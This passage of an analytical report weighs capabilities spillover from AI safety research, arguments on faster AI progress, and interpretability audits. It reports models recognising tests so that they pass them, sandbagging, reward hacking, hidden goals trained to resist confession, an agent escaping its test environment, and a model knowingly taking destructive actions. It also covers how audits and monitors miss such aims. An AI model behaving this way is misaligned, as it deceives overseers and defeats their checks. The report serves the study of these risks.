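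In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this distinction in the benchmarks, or standard tests, that safety researchers use. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination explained about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as the model's capability score.

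They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation ranges from −100%, when the rankings are reversed, to 100%, when they are identical. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. In the results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

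| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, scored to match human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment by age, gender and race | 33.2% |
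| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. They found a similar pattern using estimates of the computing power used to train 21 of the models, which had a correlation of 83.1% with TruthfulQA scores.

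The study shows that more capable models do better on TruthfulQA, but it does not measure whether research on truthfulness makes more capable models arrive sooner. In the break-even rule, a high correlation is more informative about D than about d. If next year's models will score higher anyway, a project that raises the score today adds little lasting safety, even if it causes no spillover. Ren and colleagues similarly advise researchers to work on problems that will remain as models grow.

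A low or negative correlation does not rule out spillover either. Sycophancy got worse as these models became more capable, so research on it was unlikely to be redundant. But a less sycophantic assistant might sell better and help fund larger models. Ren and colleagues also left out transparency research because it lacked well-established benchmarks, so their figures cannot settle the dispute about interpretability.

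*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) uses the correlation between safety work and general capability to model how much that work speeds up capabilities. In its model of a fund for safety work, this spillover outweighs the benefit once the correlation passes a threshold. The threshold is higher when powerful AI is further away and lower when more safety work remains to be done. In one version, spillover grows in proportion to the fund while safety gains grow more slowly, so a programme that helps at a small scale could do harm at a large one. However, the model assumes that the correlation determines how much spillover occurs, which Ren and colleagues did not test.

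Later studies support part of the original finding. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that remained after they removed those that were saturated or had formatting problems. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others on the same topic, although the correlation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

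They also found that how a benchmark is scored can matter more than its subject. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge resembled one another more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing did. Some correlations in such studies may therefore reflect the test's format.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Scores on two knowledge tests correlated at +0.60 with success at customer service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. With about 40 models instead of 21, the last two correlations moved to −0.16 and +0.34, with wide margins of error. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks, a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, vanished with 18. Correlations from a couple of dozen models, like those in *Safetywashing*,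 are therefore rough estimates.

A more direct test would be to apply a safety technique to one model and measure how much its safety and general capabilities change. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends that researchers report both results. This would help identify technical spillover, but it would miss the effects of money, talent and attention. A test of RLHF in 2020 could have shown that it made a model more helpful, but not how much investment would follow ChatGPT.

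## Whether faster AI progress raises risk in every scenario

Capabilities spillover counts against a safety project only if it is harmful for powerful AI to arrive sooner. People who worry about AI risk usually assume it is, because there would be less time to prepare. But there are also arguments that faster progress can lower risk, and both views rely on assumptions that hold only in some scenarios.

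### What people could do with more time

Extra time is most obviously useful for alignment research. If researchers need eight years to make very capable systems reliable and those systems arrive in six, two more years could prevent a catastrophe. Two more years would achieve little if ordinary training already makes the systems reliable. They would also achieve little if the problem takes fifty years to solve, unless people used them to agree on a long halt.

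Governments and the public need time too. A legislature may take years to pass a law, and an agency may need years more to hire the staff to enforce it. AI tools probably speed up this work much less than they speed up programming. Voters learn about AI partly by living with it, so when new systems arrive quickly, they have little chance to form a view of any of them. This time is valuable even if alignment is easy, because people can still use a perfectly obedient system to do great harm.

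### How faster progress could lower risk

One argument for faster progress is that a pause lets unused computing power build up, which researchers call an overhang. Suppose developers agree not to train larger models for two years, while the world's stock of AI chips triples every year. When the agreement ends, they could use nine times as much computing power as before. People would then face one sudden jump in capabilities instead of several smaller steps that they could learn from. Unused research ideas can build up in the same way.

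An overhang can undo part of a delay, but it doesn't normally make powerful AI arrive earlier than it would have without the delay, because even developers who catch up completely only return to the original date. The delay therefore does harm only if gradual change would have been worth more than the extra time with weaker systems. Developers might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for larger models, which would make the later jump smaller.

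OpenAI's recent history may be an example of an overhang. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In early 2026, according to this account, the company solved the problem, applied two years of research at once and used its spare computing power to train a quick series of larger models. But OpenAI's models had kept improving in the meantime. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the later model o3 were about equally good at predicting text but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well, so the overhang was smaller in general capability than in pretraining.

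Faster progress might also help a cautious developer stay ahead of reckless ones. A company with a six-month lead can spend up to six months on safety without losing first place. OpenAI gave up development time for safety in September 2026, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from its test environment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company said the pause had "a real competitive cost".

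This argument holds only if the leading company is cautious and stays so under pressure. Wei Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists the difficulty of winning a race under safety constraints as a problem that too few people recognise. The argument is also a weak excuse for spillover from published research, since a published technique helps every company and may leave the lead unchanged. Keeping the field small also has risks. In *Quotes*, a collection of remarks on how safety work can backfire, the policy expert Helen Toner says that a few companies may be easier to coordinate and regulate, but that powerful technology in very few hands has usually turned out badly.

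*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a more general argument that faster technological development could lower the total risk. In its model, a civilisation already has dangerous technology, so standing still isn't safe either. Faster development shortens the time that people spend at each level of technology. It also makes them richer sooner, and richer societies will sacrifice more for safety. The yearly risk can therefore rise for a while and then fall.

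For example, suppose a civilisation has a 1% risk of destroying itself each year until it develops a defence in 20 years. Its total risk is about 18%. If all technology advances twice as fast, the defence arrives in 10 years and the total is just under 10%. But if the faster pace also doubles the yearly risk to 2%, the total is again about 18%. If it triples the yearly risk to 3%, the total is about 26%, so the faster pace is more dangerous.

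Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration itself contributes enough to the danger. Aschenbrenner's early version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, also describes a case where catastrophe may be unavoidable because risk grows strongly with the economy while research yields less and less. The newest version, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), finds that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Growth above that rate would still increase total risk.

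This result is hard to apply to AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider an acceleration of all technology, including protective technology, whereas spillover mainly speeds up AI. AI could help to develop vaccines and other defences, but only if it is reliable. Much of the danger may also come from a single step, such as the first release of a system that nobody can control. Reaching that step sooner doesn't remove it, and leaves less time to prepare.

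The benefit also depends on people responding to the danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the yearly risk in the newer model as m̃C^εx^β, where C is consumption, x is the share of output that people consume rather than give up for safety, and the other symbols are constants. As consumption grows, the risk falls only if people reduce x enough. If the values of powerful AI become fixed before people recognise the danger, they may never make this reduction. A 2019 comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* adds that fear of falling behind can make countries spend on dangerous technology however rich they are.

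Even if AI would end other existential dangers, whether faster progress lowers total risk depends partly on how large those dangers are. Suppose they add 0.1 percentage points of existential risk a year. Getting AI a year sooner then lowers total risk only if the lost year of preparation would have reduced the risk from AI by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The arguments work best under different conditions:

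| Argument | Timeline | Takeoff | Alignment difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower progress gives alignment researchers time | Too short for them to finish otherwise | Any, but a fast one makes early preparation more valuable | Hard, but solvable with the extra time |
| Slower progress gives governments and the public time | Shorter than laws and institutions need | Any, but a fast one leaves less time to react | Any |
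| Faster progress prevents an overhang | Long enough for unused chips to pile up | Gradual unless a delay causes a jump | Moderate, so that people can learn from each step |
| Faster progress protects a cautious leader | Short enough for today's leader to stay ahead | Fast, so that a few months matter | Hard enough to need care, but solvable within the lead |
| Faster progress ends other dangers sooner | Long enough for yearly risks to add up | Slow enough for society to respond | Easy |

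### How the answer depends on probabilities

Suppose faster AI progress does b units of good if alignment is easy and h units of harm if it is hard. If p is the probability that alignment is hard, the average effect is (1 − p)b − ph, which is negative when p is greater than b/(b + h). If b is 1 and h is 9, the threshold is 10%, so someone who thinks alignment is probably easy, but sees more than a 10% chance that it is hard, would still expect acceleration to do harm on balance.

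Informed people could be on either side of that threshold. In *Quotes*, the interviewer Rob Wiblin says informed people's estimates of the probability of a catastrophic loss of control over AI range from 0.1% to 50%. This range suggests that people with the same values for b and h could still disagree about the sign, although losing control isn't the same as alignment being hard.

The values of b and h are also uncertain. If extra time would help in only a third of the hard cases, the average h falls from 9 to 3 and the threshold rises to 25%. If an overhang would undo half the benefit of going slower, h falls from 9 to 4.5 and the threshold rises to about 18%. With both adjustments, h is 1.5 and the threshold is 40%. But governments may need time even where alignment is easy. If that lowers b from 1 to 0.25 while h stays at 9, the threshold is below 3%. If it makes b negative, acceleration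 is harmful in both scenarios, whatever their probabilities.

### When solving visible problems leaves less time for hidden ones

Safety research could also bring powerful AI into use sooner without making any system more capable. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while they can see an unsolved problem. Once researchers solve it, leaders have less reason to wait, which leaves researchers less time to work on illegible problems.

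Suppose researchers need six years to solve the visible problems and eight to solve the hidden ones, and leaders release a system as soon as they see no remaining problem. At release, the hidden problems will still be two years from a solution. If a project solves the visible problems one year sooner, leaders will release the system when the hidden problems are still three years from a solution. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative value. Making a hidden problem visible, however, is almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution.

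This conclusion depends on leaders waiting. A commenter doubted that they would, and noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders will release systems with obvious flaws anyway, fixing those flaws doesn't bring their release forward. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is evidence for Dai's side, since it followed a failure the company could plainly see. Leaders seem to wait in some cases, so the harm Dai describes is possible but not certain.

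Another commenter distrusted any argument that an obvious improvement is harmful because other people will respond badly to it. Dai answered that the same reasoning would excuse capabilities research, because a more capable system also does harm only if someone releases it too soon or fails to secure it. The commenter thought capabilities research was different because its researchers build the dangerous system themselves. That makes them more directly responsible, but it doesn't show that the indirect effect of safety work is small.

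Dai also considers Paul Christiano's argument that human-feedback training is a first step towards solving a less visible problem, how to supervise systems more capable than people. By that reasoning, work on a visible problem is worthwhile if it brings forward the solution to a hidden one by at least as much as it brings forward the release. Dai replies that there may be even less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. A critic of human-feedback training worried instead that solutions to visible problems often make the hidden ones worse.

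Some hidden problems might be able to wait. One participant suggested that people could answer most of Dai's philosophical questions after building powerful AI, as long as they could still correct it. But they would first have to work out how to keep AI correctable, and whoever controls the corrections could change good values into bad ones. Dai's argument is weak if the hidden problems can wait, or if alignment is so easy that there are few of them.

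### The value of time at the end of 2026

Evidence from late 2026 suggests there is less time left than many people had expected. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. Perplexity measures their error, so lower is better, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses 13 of the models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. On a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The loss now falls 7.1 times as fast, so it improves as much in about seven weeks as it previously did in a year.

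This doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. If gw's account is right, part of the change is a single burst of delayed progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that OpenAI's way of measuring the loss may have produced the curve's shape, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Two broader capability measures show no similar break. To explain this gap, METR researchers suggest that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

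METR's study of Anthropic came closer to measuring overall progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) identifies as most informative.

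Forecasters disagree about what happens next. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress will then speed up further, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical. Naam found that benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with an 80% success rate were 33 times the figure from data on work inside OpenAI and 41 times the figure for Google.

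The evidence for shorter timelines is stronger than the evidence for a fast takeoff. A month is less than 1% of a ten-year timeline but more than 8% of a one-year timeline, so losing a month probably matters more now that timelines look shorter. However, a single discovery also saves less time than it used to, because the field moves faster. If the whole field works twice as fast, an idea that would once have saved a month saves about two weeks. Safety researchers may keep up if AI speeds up their work as much as it speeds up AI development, but governments and the public will probably have less time to adjust to each new generation of systems.

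OpenAI and Anthropic both want a way to slow AI progress. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. As Constantin explains, a company could pass each limit only after showing that it had enough safeguards, and the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a common measure. They don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

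Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes work on shared measures and argues that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, but points out that pretraining loss doesn't capture what models learn from reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's objections, a limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods, which would create an overhang of ideas. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power.

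If such limits worked, spillover would do less harm. A more efficient training method might bring a company to the next limit sooner, but the company would still have to wait there for its safeguards. Closely spaced limits would also keep an overhang from causing one large jump, since a company could advance only to the next limit. But without an agreement that companies follow, a discovery that speeds up AI still leaves everyone less time to prepare.

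The proposed limits would also make Dai's argument more important. If a company may continue once it shows that people can monitor its models, better monitoring directly makes the next generation of models arrive sooner. That is good if monitoring was the main unsolved problem, but if there are serious problems that the agreed tests don't cover, it leaves less time to find them.

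## What interpretability research contributes in different scenarios

Interpretability researchers hope to find problems that behavioural safety tests miss. These tests show only what a model did while being tested, so a model that behaves well because it recognises the test will pass. Its internal processing may still contain signs of the problem. How much interpretability helps depends on how well the methods work, when they are ready, and what companies do with the results.

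### How the main methods work

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in many steps before it produces each word. Interpretability methods extract different kinds of information from these numbers.

Researchers use a probe to detect one property. They record a model's activations while it does two contrasting things, such as answering honestly and lying, and find a weighted sum of the activations that is high in one case and low in the other. Calculating the same sum for new text takes so little computation that they can monitor a model as it works. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect cheating on tasks in real time. But a probe detects only what its designers thought to look for, and it may respond to some other difference between the two sets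 of examples.

Sparse autoencoders can reveal things nobody was looking for. Amodei explains in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that most individual neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated words and concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary. These entries, called features, often match ideas that people recognise, such as hedging or hesitation. Researchers at Anthropic, which Amodei leads, found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

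Circuit tracing follows how features influence one another. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". By April 2025, researchers had found, by hand, only a small number of the millions of circuits that Amodei expects a model to contain.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. The tool uses two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The trained tools recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations,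 but the training doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true.

Researchers can also change activations. In steering, they add or subtract the pattern for a concept and see how the model's behaviour changes.

Auditors could use these methods to search a model for hidden aims before its release. Investigators could use them to explain why a system failed, so that developers could fix the cause as well as the symptom. The results might also persuade decision-makers. Amodei argued in 2025 that nobody had caught a model "red-handed" with deceitful or power-seeking thoughts in a real-world setting, so the debate rested on theoretical arguments that some people found compelling and others laughable.

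### What audits of real models have found

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (August 2025) called interpretability one of his favourite research areas but could not point to a success story in AI safety. He gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had become extremely flattering. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced it by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knew, no interpretability method had provided a warning or helped with the fix. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests began to fail.

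Soon afterwards, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but largely because it had become better at recognising them. When researchers subtracted the activation pattern for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes this work in its interpretability section. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) treats it as a case where interpretability researchers restored Anthropic's ability to evaluate a model. The best pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of investment.

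The 8% is a rough figure because steering removed only part of the test awareness and can have side effects that make a model behave worse for unrelated reasons. Still, the experiment gave Anthropic good reason to distrust the 0%, which behavioural testing alone might not have done.

The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 produced a finding that was easier to confirm. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Natural language autoencoders showed references to the other language well before the model switched to it, along with a fixation on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

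The same tool also found signs of test awareness that the models did not express in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports these signs 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions during coding, on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1% of the time in real conversations with users. Nobody can check these percentages directly, but they fell when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the test prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that the tool detects something related to test awareness, but weaker evidence that the percentages are accurate.

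In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its audit of Mythos 5 found the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its internals indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressive while taking them. This finding lets a developer rule out a simple misunderstanding of the rules, which would need a different remedy.

Serious failures have increased the demand for such explanations. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that in November the company brought in Goodfire and three other organisations to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.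 But a company's willingness to pay for explanations does not show that they are correct, and real audits rarely have known answers to check them against.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers get around this problem with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and an auditor tries to find it. In Anthropic's version, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 had one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor with natural language autoencoders identified the motivation in 12–15% of attempts, without seeing the training data that had caused it. With other interpretability tools or none, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that models trained to answer questions about activations outperformed every other interpretability method in the comparison at extracting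 secrets from models trained to keep them.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. The investigator was a small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each target and tool.

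| Investigator's additional tool | Reads or changes the target's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Many varied texts for the target to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the target to answer as if it were the user | No | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the target's answers must begin with | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | No | 30.9% |
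| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Some interpretability tools helped on the easier targets. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had only the milder training against confession, the five tools that use model internals had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. These tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. On targets with the stronger training against confession, tools that had helped elsewhere often made results worse.

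The investigator caused part of the trouble. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes ignored a useful tool, could not separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to form a guess from good evidence. A more capable investigator might therefore get more out of the same tools.

A real auditor also doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The UK AI Security Institute recreated that uncertainty in a game about sandbagging, where a model conceals what it can do. Some of the models were not sandbagging but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports that the auditors misjudged most of the models. Deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tasks, but they also falsely flagged harmless habits such as using double negatives.

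All of these games use behaviours that researchers planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines behaviours that arose on their own. In one example, the model Gemma misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the misleading names had probably caused the error.

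The researchers collected many such experiments and asked an AI predictor whether each edit would change the model's behaviour. Some predictors saw only the transcript, while others could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of the three tools improved the predictions across two target models and predictors from three companies, even after a long search for better settings. The tools usually showed both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never showed that the feature caused the behaviour. Natural language autoencoders stated the causal link outright for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

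This result weakens the case for these tools as general explanations of behaviour. It is weaker evidence against using them to find hidden aims, since a tool could reveal a secret loyalty and still be useless for predicting a coding error. The test also excluded steering, the method behind the Sonnet 4.5 result, because a predictor that could intervene in the model might have run the experiment instead of predicting its outcome. Even so, success rates on planted behaviours probably overstate success on natural ones, because training a model narrowly on one behaviour may leave unusually clear traces.

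### Short and long timelines

Amodei bet in April 2025 that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5–10 years (2030–2035). He also thought that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If both estimates were right, the complete method would come years too late to diagnose the first such systems. Anthropic's target was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

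Two leading teams have since turned to work that could be useful sooner. Google DeepMind's team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now judges its methods by whether they solve practical safety tasks. It was disappointed with progress on the earlier goal, and thought AGI within 2–5 years likely enough to prioritise work that would be ready by then. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founders, told Wiblin in an interview that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar move at Anthropic towards research that should help immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

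One of Lindsey's reasons is that interpretability tools are increasingly needed. Auditors can learn a lot by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. On a short timeline, interpretability therefore becomes necessary while its methods are still immature.

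Practical interpretability tools are useful whether powerful AI arrives soon or in decades, though they may stop working on later models. If powerful AI is decades away, a deeper understanding of networks could be worth more, and the shift to practical work might leave too few researchers pursuing it. Google DeepMind disagrees and would keep working on practical tasks even if powerful AI were 20 years away, because frequent feedback speeds up research.

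Cammarata is also optimistic about the ambitious programme. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that networks are far less tangled than the field had believed, and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model made sense, but 99–100% did after ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data. If the hypothesis is right, full understanding may be closer than Amodei's estimate implied, but a hidden aim could still depend on many readable neurons interacting over a long series of actions.

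### Fast and slow takeoff

In a slow takeoff, researchers can test their tools on each generation of models and learn from real failures before the next generation arrives. In a fast takeoff, AI systems will have to do most of the interpretability research. They already do a lot of it. They label the features that sparse autoencoders find, and they acted as auditors in most of the games described above.

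More labour does not guarantee better methods. Karvonen and colleagues left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to improve the instructions and settings for each of their three tools, but it produced no gain. Checking the results could also become a bottleneck. One of their automated investigations costs about $1–2, so a million dollars buys at least 500,000 of them. A person who reviewed 20 a day, 250 days a year, would need a century to review that many.

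People will need findings that they can check without trusting the system that produced them. Natural language autoencoders make this difficult because one copy of the model under suspicion describes an activation in text, and another copy rebuilds the activation from that text. A false description should make the activation harder to rebuild, but the two copies could also succeed with text that people misread. Experiments on prompts are safer because anyone can repeat an edit to a prompt and count how often a behaviour occurs with and without it, whichever system suggested the edit. A misaligned AI investigator could still avoid the experiments that would expose it, so people would have to choose some experiments themselves. Building such checks now would help in a fast takeoff even if today's interpretability tools become obsolete.

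### How hard alignment is

If alignment is easy, interpretability is partly redundant, because ordinary testing and retraining would catch most problems, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. Interpretability would still help with debugging, and Amodei hopes it could reveal what dangerous knowledge a model has and block the tricks people use to extract it. The main downside would be the time researchers spend on it, though some false alarms would also delay safe systems.

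The methods could matter most if alignment is moderately hard, where a model with a bad aim may pass its tests but still carry detectable traces of that aim. Even a weak tool is useful in this case if auditors can use it repeatedly. An auditor with a 13% chance per attempt, close to the result in Anthropic's game, would succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 94% of the time. With a 3% chance per attempt, the figure would be about 46%. Real attempts would not be independent, since a tool that misses an aim once may keep missing it. The auditors would also have to recognise two or three correct answers among 20 without knowing whether a hidden aim existed. They would need confirmation from outside the tool, like the faulty training data behind the language switching.

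If alignment is very hard, a clean audit is weak evidence of safety, because advanced systems may conceal their aims from every available method. AuditBench shows this on a small scale, where stronger training against confession can defeat tools that work elsewhere. But one confirmed hidden aim would show that a system is unsafe and could help to justify a halt. It would be more persuasive than an experiment with planted misalignment, which sceptics can dismiss as artificial. Evidence from inside a model could also show whether an accident was a mistake or a knowing violation. Such evidence would lower risk only if leaders accepted the method and then held the system back, and competitors might not do the same.

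### False assurance

Apart from any gain in capabilities, the most serious harm from interpretability is that a company may find some deception with a tool and assume it has found all of it. Finding some makes this mistake easier to make because it gives the company a reason to trust the tool.

Natural language autoencoders show why the mistake would be hard to notice. They sometimes invent details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. A reader can catch that error by checking the text, but has no such check for a claim about the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods before fully trusting them. A detector can also score well on tests for the wrong reason. Google DeepMind's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would score well on a benchmark but miss strategic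 deception.

Whether an imperfect audit raises or lowers risk depends on what the company would have done without it. Suppose a model has a dangerous hidden aim with probability p, an audit finds a share r of such aims, and the company releases the model whenever the audit finds nothing. The chance of a dangerous release is then p(1 − r). Suppose also that without the audit, the company would have released the model with probability q, whether or not it was dangerous. The chance would then have been pq, so the audit lowers the risk only if q is greater than 1 − r.

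If a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous aim and an audit finds half of such aims, releasing the model whenever the audit finds nothing carries a 10% chance of a dangerous release. The audit lowers the risk if the company would have released the model anyway, since the chance would have been 20%, but raises it if the company would otherwise have waited. An audit that finds only 13% of hidden aims lowers the risk only if the company was more than 87% likely to release the model without it.

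Companies released powerful models for years without inspecting their internals, so q, the chance that a model would be released without an audit, has probably been close to 1. Even weak audits have therefore probably helped. That could change under OpenAI's proposed limits on AI progress, since a company might need a clean interpretability audit to satisfy them. In that case q would be low, and the audit would have to be very good to avoid doing harm.

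In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda criticises the view, which he once held, that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful systems.

The usual reply is that evidence from several imperfect methods is still better than none. Amodei similarly says that progress in interpretability is not all-or-nothing, since each advance improves people's ability to diagnose problems. Suppose behavioural tests miss half of all hidden aims and a probe misses 60%. Together they miss 30% if their failures are independent, but still miss half if the probe finds only aims that the tests also find. The real figure is probably in between, because a model that conceals its aims well may defeat both.

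Interpretability can also remove false assurance from other sources, as it did when Sonnet 4.5 scored 0%. The reply is therefore convincing as long as decision-makers know roughly how much their methods miss. So far they can measure this mainly by testing the methods on models with deliberately planted aims. An auditor who applies the detection rate from those tests to a real model could give false assurance, even if the rate was measured honestly.

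## How interpretability research can make models more capable

Someone who understands how a model does a task can often see how to make it do the task better. Engineers have used interpretability findings to design a new type of language model, choose training data and reduce false statements. Potts counts improvements to models among the field's successes. People who fear acceleration see them as spillover, and under the break-even rule each project must do enough for safety to make up for the time everyone else loses because of it.

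### From induction heads to H3

The best-known case began with a discovery about attention heads, the components of a transformer language model that bring information from earlier words to the current one. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described a type they called induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text. If an article has mentioned "Marie Curie" and "Marie" appears again, an induction head makes "Curie" a more likely next word.

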